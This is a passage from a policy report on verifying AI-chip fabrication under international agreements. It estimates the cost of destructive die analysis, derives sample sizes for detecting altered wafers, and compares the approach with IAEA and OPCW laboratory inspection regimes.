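The first die of a new design needs preparation. Suppose the laboratory strips one practice die to work out the removal recipes, and five specialists spend half a year labelling images and building a library of cells. The table adds the cost of this preparation to the other costs. In every case, the laboratory images eight surfaces with fine pixels.

| | Low | Middle | High |
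|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope speed | As quoted | Half | One fifth |
| Imaging (days) | 110 | 220 | 550 |
| Delayering (days per surface) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Allowance for mishaps and rescans | None | 25% | 50% |
| **Time on the line (days)** | **140** | **350** | **1,050** |
| Price of the line | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Correction | 90% automated, 10 seconds per remaining alarm | 10 seconds per alarm | 1 minute per alarm |
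| | | | |
| Preparation ($ million) | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Time on the line ($ million) | 1.5 | 6.6 | 28.3 |
| Computing and storage ($ million) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Correction ($ million) | 0.2 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| **Total ($ million)** | **2.6** | **10.7** | **47.5** |

The high case is unlikely because it combines several kinds of bad luck, and an inspectorate would buy more microscopes or settle for a shallower analysis rather than wait nearly three years for one result. The low case is also unlikely at first, because it requires a microscope that runs at full speed for months and an operator who never ruins a die. Even the low case costs ten times the highest market price from around 2000, which was for a far smaller chip.

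### Which input matters most

With every input at its middle value, the total is about $11 million. The next table shows how that total changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Better case | Total ($ million) | Worse case | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel width | 3.5 nm throughout | 7 | 1 nm throughout | 22 |
| Correction | 90% automated | 9 | 1 minute per alarm | 22 |
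| Microscope speed | As quoted | 8 | One fifth | 18 |
| Delayering per surface | 1 day | 9 | 5 days | 15 |
| Price of the line | $10 million | 7 | $30 million | 14 |
| Mishaps and rescans | None | 9 | 50% extra | 12 |

Pixel width affects the total most and is also one of the easiest inputs to investigate. A laboratory could image a few square millimetres of a leading-edge die at several pixel sizes to find the pixel size at which the software starts to confuse neighbouring wires. At the middle speed, imaging 5 mm² with 1 nm pixels would take less than four hours per surface.

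Automating correction saves only about $2 million in the middle case, because the microscope is the main expense. Automation would save far more if each alarm took a minute to clear. With the manual methods of 2021, labour would cost more than everything else combined.

### Repeat dies and layout comparison

A second die of the same design needs no preparation, and the laboratory can compare it with the first. If the software misreads the same structure in the same place on both dies, an analyst has to check it only once. Dust lands in different places, so an analyst has to check the false alarms it causes on each die. Dust caused 31% of the Bochum group's false alarms. At that share, correction would cost $0.7 million for the second die, down from $2.3 million for the first.

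A repeat extraction would still cost $7.6 million, because imaging and delayering take as long as before. An inspector who has a layout file or an earlier die to compare against can save more by imaging less or using coarser pixels. The estimates below use the middle values and allow five days to thin the die when the laboratory examines only the transistor layer.

| Analysis | Time on the line (days) | First die ($ million) | Repeat die ($ million) |
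|---|---|---|---|
| Full-chip extraction | 350 | 10.7 | 7.6 |
| Comparison of all 30 surfaces, 3.5 nm pixels | 150 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Comparison of the transistor layer, 1 nm pixels | 34 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Spot check of 1% of the transistor layer, 1 nm pixels | 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The comparison of all 30 surfaces depends on whether software can check the finest wires with 3.5 nm pixels when given their intended positions. If it can't, the imaging costs as much as in a full extraction, although the correction should still be easier.

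Comparing later dies with the first shows only that they match. If the fab had altered the first die too, every later one would pass. The laboratory would therefore have to check the first die against the declared layout file.

A spot check needs too little imaging to require a multi-beam microscope. An ordinary SEM could image the 800 small squares suggested earlier in about 300 hours. UIUC charges outside users about $105, again apparently per hour, for one of its electron microscopes, so the imaging would cost around $31,000. A laboratory could also buy its own microscope. Syracuse University's *Up Close and Unmatched* (2026) puts the cost of a new conventional electron microscope at $335,000, less than a tenth of the price of the 61-beam machine.

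## How many samples a fab verification regime would need each year

The number of dies an inspectorate must analyse each year depends on what kind of cheating it wants to catch, how much of it, and how certain it wants to be. Most proposals for AI agreements leave these choices open. Once they are made, a short formula gives the number of samples, which can be compared with what laboratories could handle.

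### What the proposals ask for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of chip fabs.

Proposals for sampling chips usually don't specify how many to sample. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check that they contain the monitoring hardware the agreement requires. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for a small number of randomly selected chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the design of a security chip and comparing it with scans of randomly selected copies.

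Two proposals are more specific. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want every AI chip to come with a "guarantee processor" that checks how the chip is used. They suggest that inspectors test a small random sample of the finished devices, for example one in 1,000. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance that at least one lands in the sample is:

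1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Much of this testing would involve running the device and trying to tamper with it. Aarne and Petrie say that expensive steps such as thorough imaging could cover only a random subset of the sample, but don't say how large. If inspectors imaged a tenth of the sampled devices, they would have about a 10% chance of catching the batch through imaging alone. To reach 95%, they would have to image three of every 1,000 devices made. But a guarantee processor could be much smaller and simpler than an AI chip, so a laboratory should be able to analyse one far more quickly.

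Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the largest numbers. For a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation among 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year if the violation involved 10,000 chips, or 58,000 if it involved 100,000. They would pick chips by their identifiers, mostly at data centres and storage sites, and check them for tampering without destroying them.

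The 2.5 billion figure is deliberately pessimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. With that number, Baker's formula gives about 460 to 4,650 chips a year. Inspectors could easily look at that many chips in a server room, but it would be a lot for a laboratory to take apart.

### From a detection target to a sample size

Suppose a fab alters 5% of its wafers. A wafer picked at random then has a 95% chance of being clean, two wafers have a 0.95² chance of both being clean, and n wafers have a 0.95ⁿ chance. The inspector catches the fab if at least one wafer in the sample is altered, so:

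detection probability = 1 − (1 − violation rate)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 − detection probability) ÷ ln(1 − violation rate)

For a 95% chance of detecting at least one violation when the violation rate is 5%, the inspector needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4 samples, which rounds up to 59. The table gives other combinations.

| Violation rate | 50% detection | 80% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
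|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% detection, the sample size is roughly three divided by the violation rate. It barely depends on how much the fab produces: 59 samples are enough for 2,000 wafers or 200,000. (The formula slightly overstates the number because it ignores the fact that an inspector never picks the same wafer twice. This only matters when the sample is a large part of the output.)

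Finding rare violations by destructive analysis is very expensive. *TPAD* (2015), a paper on protecting chips against malicious circuits, considers a batch of 100,000 chips of which 50 are altered. An inspector would have to destroy about 8% of the batch to have a 99% chance of finding an altered chip. If only one chip in a batch of 10,000 is altered, the inspector would have to destroy 99% of the batch for the same chance of finding it.

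Most violations of an AI agreement would need far more than one chip. Training a large model in secret takes thousands, which is why Baker expects random sampling to work well. But Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a powerful model from a protected data centre may require only one compromised device. Destructive sampling has almost no chance of preventing such a theft.

For some other kinds of verification, even a large sample is easy to check. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for records of data-centre traffic and calculate that 3,200 randomly chosen records would reveal 0.1% misreporting with 96% probability. Computers do most of the checking, whereas 3,200 dies would keep hundreds of analysis lines busy for a year.

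### When the laboratory makes mistakes

The formula assumes that the laboratory recognises every altered die it receives. If it recognises only some of them, the inspector must multiply the violation rate in the formula by that share. The Bochum group's first method found 37 of 40 altered cells. If each altered die contained one such cell, an inspector using this method would need 64 samples instead of 59. A method that recognises half of the altered dies would require 119.

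Spot checks are much worse at finding small alterations. If 5% of chips had a single altered cell, finding one would take almost 6,000 spot checks, each covering 1% of a chip's surface, so 59 spot checks are only enough to find a different chip or a large undeclared block.

A larger sample doesn't help if the test can't detect the alteration. Cankaya and colleagues report that Ilhan and colleagues found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary, and list three of the possible attacks. A fab could change the doping of some transistors, which leaves the shapes in the layout unchanged and may not show up in ordinary images. A supplier could hide a malicious circuit in a block it sells to the chip's designer, so the die would match its layout file. Someone could also swap the die during packaging, after an inspector has taken samples at the fab.

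Mistakes in the other direction matter too. Suppose the laboratory wrongly reports a mismatch on 1% of honest dies. With 59 samples, the chance of at least one false accusation is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 45%

If inspectors took 59 samples at each of ten fabs every quarter, they would make about 24 false accusations a year. Before accusing anyone, they would want the laboratory to find the same mismatch on a second die from the same wafer. This check would take more laboratory time, but that seems worthwhile to avoid a diplomatic crisis.

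### Why samples should come from different wafers

Since a fab normally prints a whole wafer with one mask set, 59 dies from one wafer would reveal little more than a single die. The 59 samples should therefore be single dies from 59 randomly chosen wafers.

A dishonest fab has good reasons to alter only some wafers. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry (a fab that makes chips for other companies) that uses a separate mask to add a malicious circuit to a small subset of chips. Standard tests would probably miss the circuit. The foundry doesn't need to keep track of the altered chips, because the circuit can activate by itself later.

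Fabs usually move wafers in containers of up to 25, so swapping a mask is presumably easiest between batches. An inspector who picks several wafers from the same container may therefore get the same answer several times. Spreading the sample over as many containers as possible would be better.

The rule of one mask set per wafer has exceptions. Small customers often share a mask that carries several designs, and a determined fab could change masks partway through a wafer. The inspector can allow for this by also choosing the die's position on the wafer at random. The violation rate in the formula is then the share of dies that are altered, so a fab that alters half the dies on 10% of its wafers has a violation rate of 5%.

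A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 65 dies of 800 mm², so the laboratory would have plenty of spares. The inspectorate could also keep a few under seal in case the fab's government disputes the result.

### Wafers that never reach the pool

A random sample provides evidence only about the wafers that inspectors could have picked. If a fab makes 10,000 wafers and registers 9,000, destroying all 9,000 wouldn't reveal what the fab printed on the other 1,000. Any claim about the fab's total production needs a separate count.

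Most of Baker's suggestions for fabs are about this count. Inspectors could put instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, compare the fab's purchases of materials with its declared output, and permanently monitor everything that leaves the site. They could also search for undeclared machines and check the building against its declared floor plan for hidden rooms.

Detecting secret fabs would require other methods, such as satellite images, suppliers' sales records and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab can't make frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex. Wafers withheld at a known fab therefore seem the more urgent problem.

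The count has to include scrap, because every fab throws away some faulty wafers and uses others for testing. If a fab makes 30,000 wafers of AI chips a year and reports 2% of them as scrap, those 600 wafers could hold 39,000 large dies, several times as many chips as in Baker's smallest serious violation. Inspectors would need to be able to sample scrapped wafers too, or watch the fab destroy them.

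The fab also has to register each wafer before it learns which ones the inspectors want, because otherwise it could leave the altered wafers off the list. Neither side should control the random selection. Cankaya and colleagues solve a similar problem in data centres with a coin-flip protocol, in which the two sides generate random numbers together. The fab and inspectors could select wafers the same way.

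Having customers buy a few extra chips and get them analysed would not be enough. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes about secure processors, explains that the manufacturer and the company operating the chips may be working together, and that the operator has to convince other parties, who did not choose the sample. A government that offers to test its own fabs has the same problem.

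Inspectors could take samples at three stages, each with different gaps:

- **Midway through production**, the transistors and lowest wires are still near the surface, so the laboratory would have much less to strip away. But the fab could alter the layers it adds afterwards.
- **When the wafer is complete**, the sample covers every layer. It doesn't cover a swap during packaging.
- **After packaging**, the sample covers the device that customers actually receive. But the laboratory has to open the package, and inspectors have to trust the records that link the die to its wafer.

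Finished wafers seem the best choice for most samples because inspectors can see directly which wafer a die comes from. Inspectors could check for swaps by testing a smaller number of packaged devices.

### Two sampling plans

To estimate annual demand, an inspectorate needs to know how many fabs make AI chips, how many wafers they process and how many designs they print. Public figures are incomplete. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips below 20, while Koopmanschap and Barten write that there are only a handful. Ten fabs is a guess between these two estimates.

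The number of designs is even less certain. The estimate here is 50 new AI chip designs a year, including revisions, since a revised circuit needs new masks. For wafers, suppose the ten fabs together make 20 million large AI dies a year, about as many as the estimated number of frontier AI chips in the world. If every die worked, that would take:

20 million dies ÷ 65 dies per wafer ≈ 310,000 wafers a year

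That is about 7,700 wafers per fab per quarter. Real fabs would need more wafers because some dies are faulty.

In the first plan, inspectors take 59 samples from each fab every quarter:

59 samples × 4 quarters × 10 fabs = 2,360 dies a year

The second plan requires one die of each declared design, or 50 dies a year. Neither plan would use up much of the fabs' production, since even 2,360 dies are only one in 8,500 of the assumed output.

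The quarterly plan has a 95% chance of catching a fab that alters 5% of its wafers in a given quarter. With the assumed output, 5% is 385 wafers, or about 25,000 dies. A more modest cheat has better odds:

| Share of one fab's quarterly output altered | Dies | Chance of detection in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25,000 | 95% |
| 2% | 10,000 | 70% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 45% |

A fab that alters 1% of its wafers all year would produce 20,000 altered dies and have a 91% chance of being caught by the end of the year. To have a 95% chance of catching a fab that alters 10,000 dies in a single quarter, inspectors would need 149 samples per fab each quarter, or 5,960 a year across all fabs.

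The plan with one die per design catches a different kind of violation. A single die is enough to show that the design includes something it shouldn't, or that the fab has altered every copy. But if the fab alters only 5% of the wafers for one design, the single sample of that design has a 5% chance of being altered. If the fab alters 5% of the wafers for all 50 designs, the chance that at least one of the 50 samples is altered rises to 92%, so a fab trying to avoid detection would presumably alter only one design.

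This plan also gives inspectors very little information about wafers that carry a completely undeclared design. Leading-edge fabs also make phone and laptop processors, so a fab could register a wafer of AI chips as a wafer of phone chips. The pool has to include wafers registered as phone or laptop chips, or the fab could easily hide production among them. Inspectors wouldn't need a laboratory to check these wafers, because a phone processor is much smaller than an 800 mm² die and the difference is visible on the wafer.

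Many possible plans fall between 50 and 2,360 samples a year. The inspectorate could treat all ten fabs as one pool and take 59 samples a year, which works if every fab cheats at the same rate. But if only one fab alters 5% of its wafers, the overall rate is 0.5%, and 59 samples would detect the cheating just 26% of the time. Taking 59 samples a year from each fab would mean 590 in total, but a fab could then cheat for most of a year before the inspectors had all 59 samples from it.

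Accepting a lower detection probability would also reduce the number of samples needed. For a 50% chance of catching a 5% violation each quarter, inspectors need 14 samples per fab per quarter, or 560 a year in total. Whether a 50% chance is enough to deter a government depends on what it expects to gain and what would happen if it were caught. A government that cheated for a whole year would face four quarterly inspections and a 94% chance of being caught.

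### How demand compares with laboratory capacity

In the best case, an analysis line could compare one large die with its layout file in about 60 days. This assumes 3.5 nm pixels, a microscope running at its advertised speed, one day to expose each of 30 surfaces, and no accidents. A line would finish about six dies a year, so the quarterly plan would need roughly 390 lines, and the plan with one die per design would need nine.

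The table repeats this calculation with the slower estimates from the budget for one large die. The annual costs assume that the quarterly plan includes the first die of each of 50 designs, and the first die of a design costs more than later ones.

| Analysis | Days per die | Lines for 2,360 dies | Cost ($ million a year) | Lines for 50 dies | Cost ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot check of 1% of the transistor layer | 7 | 46 | 260 | 1 | 30 |
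| Whole transistor layer | 34 | 220 | 1,700 | 5 | 65 |
| Comparison of all surfaces, best case | 60 | 388 | 4,600 | 9 | 260 |
| Comparison of all surfaces, middle case | 150 | 970 | 8,700 | 21 | 340 |
| Full-chip extraction, middle case | 350 | 2,264 | 18,000 | 48 | 540 |

The number of lines needed grows in proportion to the number of fabs. With 20 fabs instead of ten, the quarterly plan would need 776 lines even in the best case. With three fabs it would need 117, which is still far more than anyone seems to have.

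In the best case, the quarterly plan would require 388 lines, or about 130 for each of the three publicly known groups that work on FinFET chips. Equipping them at $20 million a line would cost $7.8 billion. ZEISS is the only supplier of the microscope assumed here, so an order for several hundred could take years to fill.

Nine lines, which would cost about $180 million and need 45 operators, are a much more realistic goal. If each die takes 150 days, the inspectorate would need 21 lines, $420 million of equipment and 105 operators. TechInsights already employs more than 200 reverse engineers, so a new laboratory of this size would be large but not unreasonable.

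Skilled analysts are a constraint as well as equipment, and *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* lists the need for them among the reasons laboratories test so few devices this way. At the budget's middle estimate for clearing false alarms, the work on 50 designs would occupy about 700 analysts full time, many more people than it takes to run the machines. The quarterly plan would need more than 10,000, even if analysts only had to clear the alarms caused by dust on repeat dies. Automating 90% of this work would reduce the numbers to about 70 and 1,000.

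The quarterly plan therefore looks impossible with full layout comparison, at least for many years. It looks much more achievable with spot checks, especially as most of the 46 lines could use ordinary electron microscopes and would cost far less than the lines in the budget. But the inspectorate would be giving up on detecting small alterations.

### Getting results in time

Even with enough lines, results may arrive too late. Baker's estimate assumes that a serious violation requires running 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. A result after 60 days would leave time to respond, but a full extraction taking 350 days would not.

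The wait also depends on when inspectors collect the samples. If they took all 590 quarterly samples on the same day, the 388 lines couldn't start on them all at once, and the last results would arrive after 120 days instead of 60. Collecting a few samples from each fab every week would keep the lines busy without creating a queue.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that if stripping and scanning chips were too slow, inspectors could use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, scan several samples at once, or add more electron beams. It notes that this would require more equipment and more sophisticated machines, and would destroy more chips.

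Using a separate copy for each layer shortens the wait but makes the shortage of lines worse. To expose 30 surfaces on 30 different dies, working from the top, operators have to strip one die to the first surface, another to the second and so on:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 30 = 465 surfaces

At a day per surface, delayering alone takes 465 days of work per sample, compared with 30 days when the laboratory uses one die. Working from both sides of the chip would roughly halve the 465 days. An inspectorate might accept the extra work for one urgent case, but it couldn't do it for thousands of routine samples.

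More beams would help with both problems by reducing the total microscope time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that machines for writing photomasks already have 260,000 beams, compared with 91 in the ZEISS microscope. But a microscope, unlike a mask writer, has to collect the electrons from every beam separately, and the laboratory would then have to process the images much faster. Delayering would take at least 30 of the 60 days, so even if imaging took no time, the number of lines would fall by at most half.

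A small laboratory could start much sooner than a full inspection programme. The table assumes that each of the three known groups buys one suitable line. It shows how many dies they could analyse together in a year, and the chance that at least one of those dies would be altered if 5% of all wafers were altered.

| Analysis | Dies a year on three lines | Chance of including an altered die |
|---|---|---|
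| Spot check | 156 | over 99% |
| Whole transistor layer | 32 | 81% |
| Comparison of all surfaces, best case | 18 | 60% |
| Comparison of all surfaces, middle case | 7 | 30% |
| Full-chip extraction | 3 | 14% |

These probabilities apply only if the cheating is spread across all the fabs. If one fab out of ten alters 5% of its wafers, 18 full comparisons would have only a 9% chance of including an altered die. Tips from intelligence agencies or whistleblowers about which fab to sample could improve those odds a lot.

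## How nuclear and chemical inspectors ration laboratory analysis

The quarterly sampling plan requires 2,360 dies a year, far more than laboratories could analyse completely. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have managed for decades with limited laboratory capacity and few laboratory results.

### The nuclear network

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors mainly take two kinds of sample. They use nuclear material samples, such as a little uranium from a fuel plant, to check a state's records of what it holds. Environmental samples, mostly dust collected on cotton swipes, can contain traces of work that the state hasn't declared.

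The IAEA reports 1,315 samples for 2024: 681 of nuclear material, 633 environmental and one of heavy water. The 2025 total was nearly 1,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The two totals may not cover quite the same things, and inspections in Iran also fell behind in 2025 after military attacks there.

The IAEA has its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists 26 partner laboratories from 13 countries and the European Commission. Seibersdorf analyses most of the nuclear material samples but can analyse at most a fifth of the environmental ones, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*. The number of environmental samples had doubled in a decade, from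 about 300 to 600 a year, while the network had hardly grown.

Each partner laboratory handles few samples. Microscopy Australia reports that the University of Western Australia offered to raise its capacity from 20 to 40 samples a year. At 40 a year each, it would take about 13 laboratories to analyze the roughly 500 environmental samples that Seibersdorf couldn't take in 2024.

The 633 environmental samples were split into 1,240 subsamples, nearly two each. Splitting a sample lets two laboratories check each other and allows for different methods. According to the IAEA, bulk analysis gives the average composition of a whole swipe, while particle analysis examines single specks. The agency replaces each label with a code before sending a sample out, and it runs regular exercises to compare the laboratories' results.

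The agency tracks how long each step takes but doesn't seem to publish an average. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* gives a time of "days or weeks" for a swipe, which probably excludes shipping and the wait for an available laboratory.

According to the IAEA, safeguards had a budget of €162 million in 2023, plus €28 million in extra funding, and 848 staff. The money paid for inspectors, cameras and seals as well as laboratory work.

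### The chemical network

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. In March 2026 it had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries for analysing environmental samples, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have two each, and Iran has one, so governments that distrust each other have agreed on a common list.

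A laboratory needs accreditation and either three As or two As and a B in three consecutive official tests. The OPCW holds two of these tests a year, so recovering from a C probably takes at least a year. Four of the 29 laboratories had scored a C or D since 2024, and four were suspended and so could not receive real samples.

Laboratories have 15 days from opening the test samples to reporting a result, according to a scientist at the British defence laboratory Dstl quoted in WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The whole test takes much longer. The 58th test lasted from October 2025 to March 2026 (OPCW, 2026), and Dstl spent months checking the samples it prepared for the 56th.

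Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors should analyse samples on site where possible, and at least two designated laboratories must analyse any sample sent off site. The OPCW doesn't seem to publish how many samples it sends out each year. Much of the laboratories' regular work for the OPCW is probably proving that they are ready to analyse samples.

A chip inspectorate could copy these tests fairly cheaply by sending every laboratory dies of the same design, along with layout files it had secretly altered, as the Bochum group did. But comparing all the surfaces of a large die takes about 150 days in the middle estimate. Two full tests a year would leave an analysis line only 65 days for real samples, so the tests would have to cover a small part of the die.

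### Cheap checks on everything

The IAEA verified about 25,800 seals in 2024, or 20 for every sample. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the last visit, and inspectors can check newer types on site instead of sending them back to Vienna. The agency also had 1,359 cameras and 1,170 non-destructive assay systems, which measure nuclear material without taking a sample.

The material under safeguards was 240,530 "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one nuclear weapon. Inspectors took one material sample for every 350 of these quantities. Much of the material is presumably in spent fuel, which inspectors can count and watch. They concentrate on the plutonium, highly enriched uranium and processing plants that would give a state the shortest route to a weapon, and make some inspections at random.

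For chips, a photograph could serve the purpose of a seal check. A camera at the exit of each fab would record every wafer, and software would compare the size and arrangement of the dies with the declared design. If ten fabs make 310,000 wafers of AI chips a year, each camera would photograph about 85 a day, or one every 17 minutes. Wafers of phone and laptop chips would add to that number, but photographs cost little. The IAEA already uses software to review surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada.

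Photographs should be enough to catch a fab that registers large AI dies as phone chips. They won't show an altered circuit under the top layer of metal, so the laboratory would still have to take a random sample of dies and image about 1% of each one's transistor layer.

### Following up anomalies

Nuclear inspectors also take samples at places they already suspect. In 2024 they collected swipe samples at three places in Syria with alleged links to a destroyed building that was very likely an undeclared reactor. In Iran, inspectors had found uranium particles at two undeclared locations, and at the end of 2024 the IAEA was still waiting for a satisfactory explanation.

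An anomaly at a fab might be a photograph that doesn't match, a failed spot check, or an order for a mask set that fits no declared design. A mismatch on a die may start a long argument, as the Iranian particles did, so inspectors would need more dies from the same wafer.

The nuclear agency keeps spare swipes for this reason. The spares also become more useful as methods improve. For example, the agency's laboratories are now learning to measure the age of single uranium particles. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state can keep part of each sample, which gives it some protection against a laboratory's mistake.

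Dies are easy to store. If inspectors took five extra dies from each of the 2,360 sampled wafers, the yearly reserve would be 11,800 dies, or about nine square metres of silicon, which would fit in a few cabinets. The inspectorate and the fab's government could each seal the cabinets, so that neither could swap a die unnoticed.

Suppose a whistleblower later reports that a fab altered 5% of its wafers in a particular quarter. Inspectors could open the reserve for that quarter and test one die from each of the 59 sampled wafers, with a 95% chance that at least one is altered. On 31 analysis lines, comparing all the surfaces of 59 dies would take two rounds of 150 days each. The comparison would be much quicker if the whistleblower could say which part of the circuit to check.

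### How far this cuts the number of complete analyses

Suppose 1% of the 2,360 spot checks, or about 24, find an unexplained mismatch. The laboratory repeats those checks on a second die from the same wafer, and six fail again. Inspectors also choose one die from each fab every year for complete analysis, regardless of the spot-check results.

| Step | Number a year |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 310,000 wafers |
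| Spot check, including repeats | 2,384 dies |
| Complete analysis of new designs | 50 dies |
| Complete analysis of random picks | 10 dies |
| Complete analysis of unexplained mismatches | 6 dies |

The laboratory would analyse 66 dies completely instead of 2,360, a cut of 97%. If every die needed full-chip extraction at 350 days each, the work would occupy 64 lines instead of 2,264. But the new designs and random picks come with layout files, so the laboratory could use layout comparison for those and extract only the six mismatches. It would then need 31 lines in total.

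The 2,384 spot checks would take 300 hours each, which would keep about 100 ordinary electron microscopes busy for 7,000 hours a year. The microscopes would cost $335,000 each, or $34 million in total, less than the price of two analysis lines.

Even so, the programme would be expensive. At the earlier estimates of cost per die, the 66 complete analyses would cost about $420 million a year and the spot checks up to $240 million. Together they could cost more than three times the IAEA's whole safeguards budget for 2023. Without better software, clearing the false alarms from the complete analyses would take more than 750 analysts, nearly as many people as the IAEA's entire safeguards staff.

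Most of the savings come from not searching most samples for small alterations. Inspectors would rely on the complete analyses to find a few changed logic cells.

### Why a die is harder than a swipe

A nuclear laboratory usually answers a narrow question, such as whether a sample contains uranium enriched beyond the declared level. It reports a handful of numbers, and one particle can be enough to show that something is wrong. A die, however, has billions of features, and even if 99% of them match the layout file, the other 1% could hold an undeclared circuit.

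A swipe can also pick up dust from work that finished long before the inspectors arrived, so inspectors can learn a lot about a building from a few swipes. They need dozens of dies to learn about a quarter's production, because a die carries no trace of the wafers the fab printed before it.

Secrecy is also harder to maintain for chips. Inspectors can use a code to hide which country a swipe came from, but the circuit on a die identifies its designer. A full extraction would give the laboratory a copy of the netlist, which would be valuable to competitors and foreign governments. Splitting samples between laboratories in two countries would expose the design to both.

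Analyzing the chips at the fab would help. The IAEA jointly operates a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan for samples collected there. It handled about 80 samples a year, according to an older IAEA fact sheet. The agency can also measure uranium from enrichment plants on site, using a method called COMPUCEA. A chip laboratory could likewise keep its images in a guarded room at the fab and release only a list of mismatches. The fab would learn little from the images because it already has the layout file.

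Analysis lines at ten sites can't share work as easily as lines in one central laboratory. In the example above, each fab would generate enough complete analyses to fill just over three lines, so it would need four. That makes 40 lines across all the fabs instead of 31. Inspectors would also have to protect the microscopes and computers from interference by the host government.

### Whether a small risk is enough to deter cheating

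When inspectors pick dies at random, a fab can't predict which ones will get the complete analysis. Even a small chance of exposure might deter a government that has a lot to lose, and analyzing a random sample costs far less than analyzing every die.

A simple calculation shows how much it would need to lose. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *G* the gain from cheating and *L* the loss from being caught. If detection comes early enough to prevent the gain, cheating doesn't pay when:

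*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

If the result comes too late, the government keeps the gain either way, so the condition becomes:

*p* × *L* > *G*

The table applies this to a fab that alters a few logic cells on 5% of its wafers for a year. It assumes that spot checks miss the change and complete layout comparison finds it. The last column shows how many lines are needed to compare that many randomly picked dies from all ten fabs, at 150 days per die.

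| Random picks per fab a year | Chance of detection | Loss needed if detection is early | Loss needed if detection is late | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 times the gain | 20 times the gain | 5 |
| 5 | 23% | 3.4 times | 4.4 times | 21 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.95 times | 1.95 times | 58 |
| 59 | 95% | 0.05 times | 1.05 times | 243 |

The timing of a result matters little with one pick per fab, because the loss needed to deter cheating is already so large. It matters much more with 59 picks, because early detection would make cheating pointless, whereas a government caught late keeps its gain. Five picks per fab seem a reasonable compromise, though 21 lines is a lot of equipment for a 23% chance of detection.

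The calculation fails if the cheat's gain also protects it from punishment. A government that secretly trains a very powerful AI system may no longer fear sanctions a year later. *L* would then be close to zero, and a late result would not deter cheating.

Nuclear inspectors work to much shorter deadlines. They aim to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2026). A spot check that takes five days of preparation and 300 hours of imaging would meet that deadline if a microscope were free, but a 350-day extraction would miss it by more than ten months.

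Inspectors can still raise an alarm before the whole die has been analyzed. In a layout comparison, software can check each surface as soon as the microscope has imaged it. At 150 days for 30 surfaces, inspectors would get a partial result every five days on average. If the laboratory works from the back of the die, it can first check the transistors, where added or replaced logic cells should show up.

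Inspectors could also keep a batch of wafers under seal for the two or three weeks of a spot check, which would delay deliveries but might be tolerable. Holding it for 150 days would be hard to justify because AI chips go out of date so quickly.

### Building a dedicated laboratory

The nearest precedent is the IAEA's rebuilding of its Seibersdorf laboratories in the early 2010s, which took about five years and cost around €80 million. A chip laboratory would need clean rooms and floors that don't vibrate instead of the special rooms nuclear laboratories need to contain radioactive material, so $100 million seems a fair guess for the building.

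Ten analysis lines at $20 million each and 100 ordinary microscopes would cost more than the building and bring the total to about $330 million. In the best case of 60 days per die, the ten lines could compare 60 dies a year, enough for the 50 new designs and the ten random picks. At 150 days per die, they could compare only 24.

After construction, the laboratory would have to demonstrate its competence. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, new chemical laboratories typically start with a competency test before they seek designation, and the time they need varies. Three tests at six-month intervals take at least a year, so a chip laboratory might be ready about six years after the decision to build it.

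Adding partner laboratories can also be slow. The older IAEA fact sheet listed 18 partners in nine countries, and there are now 26 in 13. Three more were working towards qualification at the end of 2024. The Western Australian laboratory qualified in 2012 and didn't offer to double its intake until about nine years later.

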